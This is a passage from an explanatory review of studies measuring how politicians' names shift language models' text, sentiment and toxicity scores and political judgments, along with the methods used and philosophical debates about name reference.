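This is stronger evidence than the surname because it shows that the first name affects a whole paragraph of the model's writing. But text can be distinctive without being about a person. Virginia scored 0.767 and Irma 0.739, presumably because Virginia is a state and Irma was a widely reported hurricane. When the researchers doubled the length of the endings, Irma rose to 0.999 and overtook Bernie. The texts may also have contained easy clues. One ending the paper prints for Donald includes the full name "Donald Trump", and if the surname stayed in, the classifier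 could easily have used it to identify the first name.

In the main run, the fiction-trained GPT's ten most recognisable names included no politician, and the top name was Philip, at 0.739. In three further runs, which used other lengths or another method of choosing words, the top name was Barack, at 0.816 to 0.981. Perhaps Obama appears in enough novels for the model to have learned about him, or perhaps the model writes strange text after a name it has hardly seen. Either could produce a high score on this test, so the score alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

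### How negative the endings are

Shwartz and colleagues next ran the same endings through a sentiment classifier and averaged the negative scores for each name. In GPT2-medium, Donald was the most negative name at 0.629, followed by Bernie at 0.565. The average name scored 0.350, with a standard deviation of 0.079, so Donald was 3.5 standard deviations above it. Among 200 names, the highest score would typically be a little under three standard deviations above the average by chance alone.

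The results for other models are less clear. The most negative name in GPT2-XL was Alice, whose score of 0.620 was further above that model's average than Donald's was above GPT2-medium's. No famous Alice appears on the list of newsmakers. In the fiction-trained GPT, nearly every name drew negative text. The average score was 0.687, and the highest, Noah's 0.808, was only 2.3 standard deviations above it. Bernie ranked eighth, but scores varied so little between names that this is weak evidence about Sanders.

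The paper's appendix reports the same test with shorter endings, longer endings and another method of choosing words, which gives 16 lists of the ten most negative names across the four GPT2 models. Hillary appears on all 16, Donald on 14 and Bernie on 13. Alice appears on seven, so her score in GPT2-XL was not purely chance, and Johnny, another name that none of the newsmakers has, appears on ten. The effect for the three politicians is therefore robust within GPT2, but the text after a name can also be negative for reasons other than a famous politician.

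The scores measure the tone of the text, not its attitude to the person. The most negative ending that GPT2-small wrote for Bernie begins by describing a progressive who supports a $15 minimum wage. Nearly all the rest is about Trump and his remarks about immigrants. The sentiment classifier counted this as negative text for "Bernie", although it contains no criticism of Sanders. The most negative ending for Hillary calls her "a most reckless candidate" and accuses her of corruption. Both endings are evidence that the name led the model to write about American politics, but only the one about Clinton is evidence of hostility to the person.

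### Name swaps in reading tests

The last experiment tested whether associations with a name could change a model's answer to a question that the text had already settled. The researchers wrote 26 short templates with places for two names. In one, the first person is good with technology, the second is a Luddite, and the model must say who is more likely to run a personal email server. The answer should depend only on the descriptions. But Hillary Clinton's use of a private email server was a major controversy of the 2016 election, so her name could lead a model to choose the wrong person.

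The researchers swapped the names in each pair and counted a flip if the model's prediction changed. They tested BERT-like models that had received extra training either to find the answer to a question in a passage (SQuAD) or to choose which of two people fits a blank in a sentence (Winogrande).

| Model and training | Flips, all names | Flips, Hillary |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large, SQuAD | 9.8% | 34.6% |
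| RoBERTa-large, RACE then SQuAD | 7.7% | 17.1% |
| RoBERTa-large, Winogrande | 2.5% | 5.4% |
| RoBERTa-large, RACE then Winogrande | 0.2% | 2.4% |

Training the SQuAD model first on RACE, a collection of reading-comprehension questions from English exams, halved the rate for Hillary. On the five templates that names affected most, however, the overall flip rate rose slightly, from 31.2% to 33.8%. Shwartz and colleagues suggest that the Winogrande models did better because their training examples use many names without referring to any particular person.

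The name Emily also caused flips, although no Emily was on the list of newsmakers. Its flip rate was the second highest in the SQuAD version of RoBERTa-large, at 19.6%, and the highest in XLNet-large, at 23.2%. The experiment used few templates, and at least some of them involved subjects associated with particular newsmakers. It shows that a first name can override the information in a text about the people in it, but it does not estimate how often this would happen in ordinary documents.

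### Names that models rarely see

Shwartz and colleagues noted that they had not examined very uncommon names, which minorities are more likely to have. Wolfe and Caliskan (2021) examined such names in *Low Frequency Names Exhibit Bias and Overfitting in Contextualizing Language Models*, which covered 3,757 American first names and the models BERT, GPT-2, T5 and XLNet. In a reconstruction of GPT-2's training text, the median name typical of white men appeared 13,593 times, compared with 679 times for the median name typical of Hispanic women.

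To find out how far a name's vector adapts to its surroundings, they collected 1,000 sentences from Reddit containing "Taylor" and put every other name in its place. They had first removed sentences in which a full name identified a public figure. For each name, they then computed the average similarity between its vectors in different sentences:

*s*(*w*) = (1 / (*n*² − *n*)) Σ_i Σ_{j≠i} cos(*w_i*, *w_j*),

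where *w_i* is the name's vector in sentence *i* and *n* is the number of sentences. A value near 1 means that the vector barely changes from one sentence to another. Rarer names had higher values in all four models, with correlations between frequency and self-similarity of -0.52 to -0.76.

A model therefore represents a rare name in much the same way in every sentence, whoever the sentence is about. If nearly all the text containing a name concerns one politician, that representation would presumably come from text about the politician. However, Wolfe and Caliskan measured how often a name occurs, not how many different people it belongs to. "Donald" is frequent on the web because of one man, so their result would suggest that its vector adapts fairly well to context. This fits the large differences between settings in the surname experiment.

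They also reported that the less common minority names were more closely associated with unpleasant words in BERT. The correlation between frequency and pleasantness was 0.492 in a test with 25 pleasant and 25 unpleasant words, but -0.021 in a test with eight of each. Neither test found a meaningful correlation in GPT-2. Rarity alone is therefore a poor explanation for a negative association.

The paper's title attributes the pattern to overfitting, meaning that the models rely too heavily on the few contexts in which they saw a rare name. This explanation rested partly on a second measurement, which compared a name's vector with its initial value before the model processed the sentence. Wolfe, the paper's first author, withdrew that measurement in *Erratum to 2021.emnlp-main.41* (2022) because of a programming error, and found no significant correlation after correcting it. The finding about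 self-similarity stands, but the case for overfitting is weaker than the title suggests.

### How a model recognises a name it knows

The 2020 experiments examined only what models wrote. In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues looked inside three newer models for the point at which a name counts as familiar. They used sparse autoencoders, which break down a model's internal activity into thousands of features, most of them inactive at any moment.

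They gathered basketball players, films, cities and songs from the database Wikidata and asked the models for facts about each. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. For each feature, they then computed how much more often it was active on the last token of known names than of unknown ones:

separation = (share of known names that activate it) − (share of unknown names that activate it).

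Some features responded almost exclusively to known entities of all four types, and others to unknown ones. In Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, the feature that best detected known entities was active on "Michael Jordan", and the one that best detected unknown entities was active on "Michael Joordan". The same two features distinguished LeBron James from Wilson Brown, an invented player. Such features were clearest in the middle layers.

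The researchers then strengthened the unknown-entity feature, and the chat version of the model refused to answer almost all of 100 questions. When they strengthened the known-entity feature instead, it refused slightly less often, and in one case it made up facts about the nonexistent Wilson Brown. The attention heads that retrieve facts from a name partly explain these results. They attend more to known names, and strengthening the unknown-entity feature reduced their attention even to names the model knew.

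This suggests a mechanism for what happened with "Donald". If a first name alone activates a known-entity feature, the model would start to retrieve facts about the person with that name who appears most often in the training text. Ferrando and colleagues did not test politicians, or first names without surnames, so this is a conjecture. A direct test would compare the feature's activation after "my best friend, Donald" and after "my best friend, Kenneth".

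The closest evidence on single names comes from Yona and colleagues' search for neurons that respond to one entity. Their list of people included David, Jacob, Paul and Peter, presumably the biblical figures. For each of the four, they found a neuron that, when reversed, made the model lose facts about that person. A common first name can therefore lead the model to retrieve facts about one particular person, at least in Qwen2.5-7B and when the prompt asks for such facts. This doesn't show that the same neuron is active when the text introduces a colleague named Paul.

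The two studies differ on misspellings. Adding one letter to Michael Jordan's name stopped Gemma from recognizing it, but most misspellings of Barack Obama's name still activated his neuron in Qwen. Both results could be right, since the studies used different models and measured different things. A model may encode some information about who is meant even when it doesn't recognize the name.

### Newer models

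No one appears to have published a repeat of the 2020 first-name tests on models from 2025 or 2026. Recent research on first names is mostly about what a name suggests about a person's sex, age or race. In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026) had six models fill a blank in a sentence with one of two first names, and collected 300,000 responses. The models favoured names that were less stereotypically male, older, more popular and whiter. Sex had the largest effect, followed by age, popularity and race. The researchers balanced such traits across names but did not examine whether a name belongs to a famous person.

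These results complicate any future test of famous names. Donald is Trump's first name, but it is also old-fashioned, so a difference between Donald and Liam could come from the name's age alone. A fair comparison would use male names from the same generation as Donald that are about as common and aren't associated mainly with one person.

Newer models can connect a name to famous people when asked. *Who Does This Name Remind You of?* (2026) describes a system that predicts someone's nationality by first prompting a language model to recall up to four real people with the same or a very similar name. A match on the first name alone is enough. Because the system explicitly asks for these associations, it doesn't show whether they affect a model's output when nobody asks for them.

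The imbalance in web text remains. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) searched part of a large web-scraped collection of captioned images for the names of about 48,000 well-known people, and found more than twice as many mentions of Donald Trump as of anyone else. Instruction tuning might teach a chatbot to ask which Donald a user means, or to assume the name belongs to someone unknown, but the tests would have to be repeated to show how well this works.

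### Whether the name refers to anyone

Researchers use "grounding" for three different things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others. The 2020 experiments tested identification, which is whether a model's output changes with a name as it would if the name picked out one person. Philosophers ask about reference, which is whether "Trump" in a model's output stands for the man himself, so that the sentence can be true or false of him. Many people mean a link to perception, such as having seen Trump or being able to recognise his face, which a model trained only on text does not have.

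Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, argue that reference does not require perception, or even accurate beliefs. They imagine ants whose tracks in the sand happen to spell "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". The tracks do not refer to the mathematician Giuseppe Peano. Then a logic student, Luke, sends the same sentence in a text message. Luke has read only one line about Peano, which wrongly credited him with Kurt Gödel's theorem, so everything Luke believes about Peano fits Gödel instead. His message is still a false statement about Peano rather than a true one about Gödel.

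They draw on a theory that goes back to the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, according to which Luke's word refers to Peano because of its history. Somebody gave Peano the name, other people picked it up from them, and it eventually reached the line that Luke read. A language model's training text has the same kind of history. The model's input is a string of symbols, but people produced those symbols to talk about Peano, so the model's words can refer to him even if it has no contact with the world.

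Mandelkern and Linzen think that whether a model's words refer depends on whether the model belongs to a community of speakers in the relevant sense. Belonging may require at least an implicit intention to use words as the community does, and they leave open whether a model can have one. They do not claim to have proved that models' words refer. They ask only about the model's words and set aside whether the model itself refers to anyone, as a speaker does.

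In *Language Models and Externalism*, Ostertag (2025) emphasizes Kripke's condition that a person who learns a name must intend to use it for the same individual as the person they heard it from. Without that condition, a word's history doesn't single out one thing. Every sample of water that people have named also contained oxygen, so oxygen is as much a part of the word's history as H2O, and something else must explain why "water" does not mean oxygen. Ostertag accepts that models' words could refer if models have such intentions, or if reference doesn't need them, but doubts that either is the case.

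Baggio and Murphy (2024), in *On the referential capacity of language models*, object to the theory itself. They hold that people, rather than words, refer to things. Luke's message differs from the ants' tracks in the mental activity it sets off in a reader, who assumes that Luke meant something. The theory also covers few words, since it is hard to say which object "democracy" traces back to, or where "here" would be for a language model.

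Baggio and Murphy still want to call a model's biography of Peano false where it gets his life wrong. They propose that the text is *about* Peano, as it would be if a person had written it, even though neither the model nor its words refer to him. Both sides therefore agree that one can check a model's statements about a named person against the facts, but they disagree about why.

In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that perception and a body are neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. On their account, a system's internal states refer to something only if learning selected them for carrying information about the world that helps the system succeed. A model that processes images could still represent only patterns of pixels.

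Researchers can measure a negative association without settling this debate, because a name can change a classifier's score whether or not it refers to anyone. But the debate matters more for first names, since nearly all uses of "Giuseppe Peano" trace back to one man, while uses of "Donald" in the training text trace back to many different people. Mandelkern and Linzen acknowledge that a model trained on many communities' text may produce words whose reference is indeterminate. When a person says "Donald", their intention settles which Donald they mean. If a model has no intentions, there may be nothing to settle which Donald the name refers to when the model writes "Donald is a" unprompted, even if every detail that follows fits Trump.

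### People who share the name

When a user supplies the name, it refers to the person the user means. If a user writes "My neighbour Donald has asked to borrow my car" and asks for advice, "Donald" means the neighbour. If the model's reply is warier than it would have been about a neighbour called Kenneth, its associations with Trump have affected its treatment of a different man. Shwartz and colleagues warned about this spillover with their example of the rejected job applicant.

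The risk depends on how strongly one person dominates the name and how many others share it. The effects were strong for Hillary and Bernie, but few people have those names. Robert and Elizabeth are very common, but GPT2-XL linked them strongly to a politician only when the text sounded like news. Donald is the worst case on the list because one person dominates the name and many others share it.

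A job application would give a full name, such as "Donald Miller", and the surname should help the model distinguish the applicant from the president. The 2020 surname and sentiment tests supplied only a first name, so the example of the applicant remains hypothetical. The danger seems greater in text that normally uses first names alone, such as private messages, customer reviews, school reports and fiction.

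Models sometimes choose the more famous bearer of a name even when the context points to another. *To Know or Not To Know?* (2024) tested models on names that can mean either a company or a person. When asked for Boeing's date of birth, the models never answered about the founder, although a company has no date of birth. For Tesla and Disney, where the person is better known relative to the company, they tended to answer about the person. The preferred reading correlated strongly with popularity on Wikipedia. Those names are surnames and brands, and all their bearers are famous to some degree. A private individual who shares a name with a president has no popularity on Wikipedia, so the correct reading depends entirely on the model giving enough weight to the rest of the text.

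## Toxicity and sentiment scores that change with the name

A classifier that scores comments also has to give enough weight to the words around a name. The scores for sentences about hating Justin Timberlake and hating Rihanna differed by 0.21, but two short sentences about singers are poor evidence of how a classifier treats ordinary comments. Prabhakaran and colleagues therefore developed perturbation sensitivity analysis, which swaps names in thousands of real comments.

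### The procedure

The tester collects comments that contain a pronoun such as "he" or "she" and replaces one pronoun in each comment with every name on a list in turn. For example, "I can't believe she won again" becomes "I can't believe Katy Perry won again". The classifier scores the original comment and each altered version. With 1,000 comments and 100 names, there are 100,000 altered comments. Nobody has to label them, because the test only checks whether the scores agree with one another.

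Prabhakaran and colleagues replaced pronouns rather than existing names because comments that already name a celebrity would bring that celebrity's associations into the test. They replaced only one pronoun in each comment, so some altered comments may read oddly, for instance when a woman's name precedes "his wife". They used equal numbers of male and female pronouns to limit any skew.

Let *f*(*x*) be the score of the original comment *x*, and *f*(*x_n*) its score once name *n* has replaced the pronoun. The analysis uses four measures:

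- ScoreSens is the average effect of one name: the mean of *f*(*x_n*) − *f*(*x*) over all comments. A positive value means that the name raises the score.
- ScoreDev is the typical spread between names: the standard deviation of *f*(*x_n*) across the names, averaged over all comments.
- ScoreRange is the gap between the two most extreme names: max *f*(*x_n*) − min *f*(*x_n*), averaged over all comments.
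- LabelDist is the change in which comments the classifier flags. If *A* is the set it flags with pronouns and *B_n* the set it flags with name *n*, LabelDist is the mean over names of 1 − |*A* ∩ *B_n*| / |*A* ∪ *B_n*|.

The four "I hate ..." sentences differ only in the name. Their toxicity scores were 0.90 for Justin Timberlake, 0.80 for Katy Perry, 0.74 for Taylor Swift and 0.69 for Rihanna, a range of 0.21 with a standard deviation of about 0.08. A filter with a cut-off of 0.75 would remove the sentences about Timberlake and Perry and keep the other two. *Digital Guardians* (2025), a study of reader comments in German newspapers, gives 0.7 to 0.9 as the recommended range of cut-offs for research with Perspective API. A cut-off of 0.7 would flag three of the four sentences, and a cut-off of 0.9 would flag only the one about Timberlake.

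As a larger example of LabelDist, suppose a classifier flags 100 comments with their original pronouns. After the swap, 5 of them fall below the cut-off and 10 others rise above it. The classifier therefore flags 95 comments both times and 110 at least once, so the distance is 1 − 95/110, or about 0.14.

### How much the scores moved

Prabhakaran and colleagues drew 1,000 comments of at most 50 words from each of four collections. They took the names from a list of controversial people because such names seemed more likely to carry associations. The list was based on how often each person's Wikipedia page was edited.

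| Source of comments | Toxicity ScoreRange | Sentiment ScoreRange | Toxicity ScoreDev | Sentiment ScoreDev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, public figures' posts | 0.118 | 0.420 | 0.025 | 0.083 |
| Facebook, politicians' posts | 0.107 | 0.360 | 0.022 | 0.070 |
| Fitocracy, a fitness forum | 0.103 | 0.364 | 0.022 | 0.071 |
| Reddit | 0.107 | 0.376 | 0.022 | 0.072 |

The sentiment model is about 1.6 times as sensitive to names as the toxicity model, after adjusting for its scale, which runs from -1 to +1 and is twice as wide. Without that adjustment, it looks more than three times as sensitive. Names had much the same effect in the fitness forum as under politicians' posts, so the sensitivity does not depend on a political setting. The ranges are about five times the standard deviations because they depend only on the most extreme names. A longer list of names would tend to produce a larger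 range, which makes ScoreRange a poor measure for comparing studies.

The average effect of any one name was small. On Reddit, some names raised the toxicity score by just over 0.03 on average, while others lowered it by almost 0.02. Politicians and actors scored higher than musicians and athletes. An increase of 0.03 changes a filter's decision only if the comment was already within 0.03 of the cut-off. The gap of 0.21 between Timberlake and Rihanna is about twice the average range, so the best-known example from the paper overstates the usual effect. (In a three-word sentence, the name is a third of the text.)

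Prabhakaran and colleagues withheld the names because they considered them sensitive, and did not identify the two models. Readers therefore cannot tell which politicians had high scores or compare those scores with the politicians' parties or press coverage.

The size of the shift correlated at -0.48 with the comment's original toxicity score. The name has more influence on milder comments, which a filter has least reason to remove. It makes little difference in a comment full of insults, presumably because the other words already make the score high.

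### Why small shifts can flip many labels

LabelDist was between 0.10 and 0.40, depending on the cut-off. Prabhakaran and colleagues take this to mean, roughly, that 10% to 40% of the comments labelled toxic could change label when a name replaces the pronoun. LabelDist can be this high even when average shifts are 0.03 or less, because it depends heavily on how many comments the classifier flags. If only 20 comments in 1,000 pass a high cut-off, and a swap removes 3 of them and adds 3 others, LabelDist is 0.26, although 994 labels have stayed the same.

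The two kinds of measure can diverge widely. A later study, *Automated Ableism* (Narayanan Venkit, Srinath and Wilson, 2023), applied the same analysis to publicly available tools, using terms for disabilities instead of names. For clinical terms such as "hearing loss", one version of the toxicity classifier Toxic-BERT had a ScoreSens of 0.01 but a LabelDist of 0.93, out of a maximum of 1. Half of the sentence templates were as harmless as "I have a ... friend", so the classifier probably flagged very few sentences, and a few changed labels would have replaced most of the flagged set.

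LabelDist also compares each name with a pronoun rather than with other names, so some of the flips may come from using a name at all. The share of labels that depend on *which* politician a comment names could therefore be lower than 10% to 40%.

For comparison, everyday words such as "deaf", "blind" and "autistic" raised Toxic-BERT's score by an average of 0.06 in the original version and 0.10 in the version trained on data meant to reduce unintended bias. These figures come from different models and sentences, but they suggest that a word for a stigmatised group can affect a toxicity score more than a controversial person's name.

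### Hitler and Gandhi

The main objection to the method is that a name is sometimes part of what a comment means, as in "he is like Hitler" and "he is like Gandhi". Scoring those two alike would make a classifier worse without making it fairer. The problem extends beyond explicit comparisons, since a remark such as "We need more people like her" is pleasant when it refers to a nurse but alarming when it refers to a terrorist.

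Prabhakaran and colleagues accept the point for individual sentences but reply that trends across a whole collection are "still indicative of systemic biases in the model". They add that testers should include comments from many contexts.

This reply is weaker than it sounds, because averaging cancels out errors that go in different directions, but a tyrant's name should push the score the same way nearly every time it matters. If the name matters in one comment in ten and should raise the score of those comments by 0.3, its average effect would be 0.03, about as large as the largest effects in the study, even with an unbiased classifier. Prabhakaran and colleagues did not count how many of their comments were ones where the name should matter. A list of controversial people makes such cases more likely, and because the names are secret, nobody can check whether the highest scores belong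 to dictators or to ordinary senators.

The reply works better when the people on the list have similar standing, because probably few comments are ruder about one mainstream party leader than about another solely because of who they are. The objection also doesn't apply to the "I hate ..." sentences, because the verb states the attitude whoever is named. A stronger test would ask people to mark in advance the comments in which the name ought to matter, and then report the results for those comments and the rest separately.

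### A test with Polish politicians

In *High risk of political bias in black box emotion inference models*, Plisiecki, Lenartowicz and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test and published the names of the politicians they used. They audited their own model, which rates Polish text from 0 (negative) to 100 (positive). The model scored the names of 24 politicians from national trust polls, each alone, in neutral sentences and in politically charged ones.

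The names alone scored between 42.3 and 56.6. The standard deviation across politicians was 3.2 points for names alone, 4.4 in neutral sentences and 1.3 in political ones. The political sentences contained words such as "support" and "against", which probably determined most of the score. This fits the earlier finding that names affect the score less when other words give a clear signal.

Politicians of the governing right-wing coalition, Zjednoczona Prawica, had the lowest scores. Those of Koalicja Obywatelska, a centrist opposition alliance, scored 5.8 points higher when the name stood alone and 2.3 points higher in political sentences. Politicians of the far-right opposition also scored higher than those of the government, so the bias was against the government rather than the right. Party and sex together accounted for about two thirds of the variation in scores for names alone, although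 the analysis covered only 22 politicians, two of them women. The researchers estimated that a surname could move a text's score by up to 6 points, about half a standard deviation.

The researchers attribute the bias mainly to the people who labelled the training data. According to the 2024 preprint of the study, 20 psychology students rated 10,000 texts, with five raters per text. If raters marked down texts that mentioned a politician they disliked, the model would learn to give lower scores to texts containing that name. To test this, they removed the 459 training texts that named any of the politicians, less than 6% of the training set, and retrained the model. The gap shrank from 5.8 points to 1.6, and the remaining party differences were no longer statistically significant.

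The labelled texts evidently contributed to the bias, but the experiment cannot show whether the raters or the texts were hostile, because removing a text also removes its rating. Plisiecki and colleagues argue against hostile texts as the source because the average rating of the texts naming a politician explained little of the bias. But the same students gave those ratings, so any bias in them should also have shown up in the average. With a median of 8.5 texts per politician, the average was probably too noisy to settle the question.

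In *Reducing social biases in text-based emotion prediction*, Plisiecki (2026) repeated the test on a model that receives each word's emotional value and grammatical role but not the word itself. Party no longer had a significant effect, though the correlation with human ratings fell from 0.88 to 0.72. When the names stood alone, however, their scores varied around the values predicted from party and sex about twice as much as in the original model. A model can therefore show no significant party effect and still score individual politicians very differently.

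### Stance detection

Stance detection determines whether a text supports or opposes a target, such as a candidate. Researchers use it to measure public opinion on social media, and a model that has learned a bias for or against the candidate could distort the result.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Biases of Large Language Models in Stance Detection*, gave two language models thousands of tweets about American politicians. For each politician, they computed the models' recall on each stance, which is the share of the tweets with that stance that a model labels correctly. Their measure of bias is the standard deviation of these recalls:

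RStd = √( (1/*K*) Σ_i (*R_i* − *R̄*)² ),

where *K* is the number of stances, *R_i* is the recall for stance *i* and *R̄* is the average recall. A model that recognises support and opposition equally well scores 0.

| Politician | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Joe Biden | 0.5 | 2.7 |
| Bernie Sanders | 4.8 | 8.8 |
| Donald Trump | 10.9 | 15.8 |

These tweets had only two stances, so the measure is half the gap between their recalls. GPT-3.5 was about 22 percentage points better at recognising one stance towards Trump than the other, compared with 1 point for Biden, though the measure does not show which stance. Instructing the model to judge only the text and leave out any attitude to the target did not improve the result for Trump, with scores of 11.4 and 16.0.

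Each politician had a different set of tweets, so the comparison did not swap names within the same text. The models also tended to classify positive tweets as support and negative ones as opposition. A furious tweet defending Trump against his critics is negative in tone but favourable to him, so many such tweets could produce the imbalance even if the name had no effect.

In *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024) kept the text constant and changed the name of a party rather than a person. They took 200 statements on immigration from Austrian election manifestos, such as "We stand for a modern and objective immigration policy", and attributed each one to four parties in turn. Four language models judged whether each statement was positive, neutral or negative about immigration. Compared with no label, the Green label made a "positive" verdict 13.9 percentage points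 more likely, and the label of the far-right FPÖ made a "negative" verdict 17.2 points more likely.

Human coders had shown the same tendencies in an earlier experiment, but only for the Greens and the FPÖ. The models also responded to the labels of the two centrist parties. In a statistical analysis designed to match the human study, the Green label raised the probability of a positive verdict by 46 percentage points for the models and 22 for the human coders.

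The Hitler and Gandhi objection applies here too, because "modern and objective" is vague and a party's record is evidence of what it means by the phrase. Readers should use that evidence to judge what the party would do in government. But a researcher comparing how the parties write about immigration should exclude it, because otherwise the parties' reputations could be mistaken for a difference between their manifestos.

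### Current moderation systems

Perspective API is about to close, and the tools that researchers and websites could use instead differ in how easily anyone can test them for name effects. Detoxify, which Hartmann and colleagues call the most used open alternative, is a free package, so a tester can run the same version again years later. OpenAI's moderation service is also free, but the company can change the model behind it without changing its label. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, two safety models with downloadable weights, apply whatever written policy the user supplies, so a name's effect could vary with the policy's wording.

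Perspective's scores depend on the version used. Jigsaw retrained it without announcing every update, and when researchers rescored a well-known benchmark with a later version, the number of texts labelled toxic fell by 49%. The effect of a politician's name could have changed just as much from one year to the next. Hartmann and colleagues have archived Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts, but testing a name swap requires scores for altered sentences, which the archive would contain only by chance.

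The newer classifiers were also trained on similar data. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) describes two versions of Detoxify, one trained on discussions between Wikipedia editors and the other on Civil Comments, a collection of reader comments from news websites. In that study, the classifiers received each comment without the one it replied to. A politician's name may then be the only clue to the topic of the discussion.

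Language models used as moderators seem to make assumptions about who wrote a comment and in what situation. *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) studied comments that human raters had judged harmless but that models flagged as toxic. Offensive words explained only some of these errors, since about half of the comments GPT-4o wrongly flagged contained none. When the researchers asked models to imagine the author and situation behind a harmless comment, the models' answers were more likely to involve politics, debate and conspiracy theories for wrongly flagged comments than for correctly cleared ones.

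To test whether such associations affect decisions, researchers put the introduction "In a discussion about *Something*, *Someone* commented" in front of 5,000 harmless comments and changed only the topic. The table shows the increase in false alarms over a neutral introduction, in percentage points.

| Topic | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 0.26 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
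| Democrats | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.18 |
| Republicans | 0.16 | 1.16 | 1.06 |

In GPT-3.5, mentioning Republicans caused 58 more false alarms in 5,000 comments, and mentioning Democrats caused 19 more. The effects are small, and the increases for Democrats in GPT-4 Turbo and Llama are too small to distinguish from chance. Wang and colleagues conclude from the situations the models generated that more advanced models have stronger associations with political topics. But GPT-4 Turbo's decisions changed least in this experiment, so stronger associations did not lead to more biased moderation.

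All three models are now old, and the experiment tested parties rather than leaders. A leader's name could have a larger effect than a party's, because the model can draw on everything it has learned about one person, or a smaller effect if the model relies more on the rest of the comment. Repeating the experiment with "Donald Trump" and "Joe Biden" as topics would help settle this. Researchers have already swapped politicians' names in sentiment tests of large language models, and *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification* reports inconsistent classifications.

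Even a small effect can matter in research that compares average scores. *F*** You Biden* (2026) used Perspective to compare the toxicity of replies to Democratic and Republican posts during the 2024 US election. The study compared the scores themselves and used no cut-off, so a shift of 0.03 would affect the result even in comments that no filter would remove. If replies to one party mention a particular leader more often, and the name alone raises the score, part of the difference between the parties would come from the classifier. Researchers could estimate that part by replacing all politicians' names with the same neutral word and scoring the replies again, or by averaging each reply's score over many names, as Prabhakaran and colleagues suggest. They can do this with Perspective only until the service closes.

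## The same sentence judged differently for different politicians

Large language models also judge a sentence differently when it names a different politician. Akram Elbouanani, Adrian Popescu and colleagues at CEA-List, a French research institute, ran the two largest tests of this. Like the 2019 tests of toxicity scores, their tests swap names, but the models have to judge the attitude a sentence expresses towards the person named.

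### News sentences with the names swapped

*Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification* (2025) used 450 sentences from European news articles, with 150 each labelled positive, neutral and negative in their attitude to the person named. The researchers put each of 1,319 names into every sentence and asked seven models for a label in English, French, Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Chinese. That makes 593,550 questions for each model in each language, and nearly 25 million in all.

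Most of the names were those of politicians who appear often in a large collection of news. The researchers balanced the list across countries and across positions from far left to far right, but they could not balance it by sex. Men made up 75% of the list and 90% of the far-right politicians on it. The list also included historical figures such as Hitler and Stalin.

A sentence like "X has limited means but contributed to solving this conflict" makes sense about almost anyone. The researchers rejected sentences that would become false if the name changed, such as one that calls Christine Lagarde the director of the IMF, and they wrote a male and a female version of each sentence they kept. Not all the sentences they kept are as neutral. In one, somebody recommends that Mussolini and Hitler "develop closer ties". A careful reader might well judge that sentence differently if Franco or Angela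 Merkel replaced Mussolini.

If the name made no difference, a model would give each sentence the same label for everyone. The researchers measure departures from this with entropy, which is zero when all the labels agree and grows as they spread out. Let *p_k* be the share of names for which a sentence receives label *k*. The entropy of that sentence's labels is

*H* = −Σ_k *p_k* log2(*p_k*),

and a model's inconsistency in a language is the average of *H* over the 450 sentences. Suppose a model labels a sentence neutral for 80% of the names and negative for the other 20%. Then *H* = −0.8 log2(0.8) − 0.2 log2(0.2), or about 0.72 bits. The maximum with three labels is 1.58 bits, when the names split evenly between them. If only 13 of the 1,319 names receive a different label, *H* is about 0.08.

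All 42 combinations of model and language had an inconsistency above zero. However, this score does not show which politicians are judged differently. The 20% in the example could all be far-right politicians or a random mix of names, and the entropy would be the same. A model that always answered "neutral" would score a perfect zero, so the researchers also report accuracy.

The sentences were hard for the models to classify. When the researchers compared prompts on the original sentences, four models achieved F1 scores of 0.59 to 0.73 in English with the prompt they later used. When a sentence is borderline, a small effect from the name is enough to change the label.

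### Party and person

The models gave more positive labels to politicians of the left, centre-left and centre than to those of the right and far right. This held on average in every language and for every model.

The lean is not a steady slope from left to right. Llama 3 70B, working in French, treated the far left no better than the centre-right. GPT-4o-mini in Arabic rated the far right significantly *higher* than the mainstream right. (The printed significance tests for GPT-4o-mini in English and in Chinese are identical in every cell, so at least one set is presumably a copying error.)

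Scores varied far more between individuals than between parties. Hitler had the lowest score the researchers mention, at -0.81, followed by Heinrich Himmler (-0.55), the British far-right politician Nick Griffin (-0.36), Stalin (-0.34), Marine Le Pen (-0.28) and Donald Trump (-0.23). The highest scores were much closer to zero: the anti-Mafia judge Giovanni Falcone (+0.14), John F. Kennedy (+0.13), and the civil rights activist Fannie Lou Hamer and former New Zealand prime minister Jacinda Ardern (both +0.12).

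These scores are probably averages of labels worth -1, 0 and +1. If so, the models labeled roughly 80% or more of the sentences about Hitler negative, although only a third of those sentences were negative about the person originally named. The models were instructed to judge the sentence, but praise of Hitler is hard to read as plain praise, so interpreting it as sarcasm can be reasonable.

The prompts may have biased Le Pen's score. Each included nine worked examples with real names, and one of them labelled a sentence about Le Pen "negative". The models therefore saw her name with that label before judging any sentence about her. Merkel's name appeared in three examples, one positive and two negative. The researchers' later audit replaced the names in its examples with "X", and Le Pen was still among the five lowest-scoring politicians.

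### Invented names

To find out what caused the lean, the researchers repeated the experiment with invented names. GPT-4 generated one for each politician, matching the politician's sex, birth year and country. If the models were reacting to those three traits, the invented names should have produced the same lean as the real ones.

Most of the lean disappeared. Inconsistency fell, and accuracy rose slightly in most cases. CEA-List's *Analyzing and reducing political bias in large language models*, a summary for general readers, reports that bias fell by about half.

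The researchers conclude that political associations are the main source of the bias, which goes a little further than the experiment allows. The control shows that the lean depends on the models' recognising the person, but an invented name lacks scandals, years in office and press coverage as well as a party. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of Trump's party from the effect of everything else that people have written about him.

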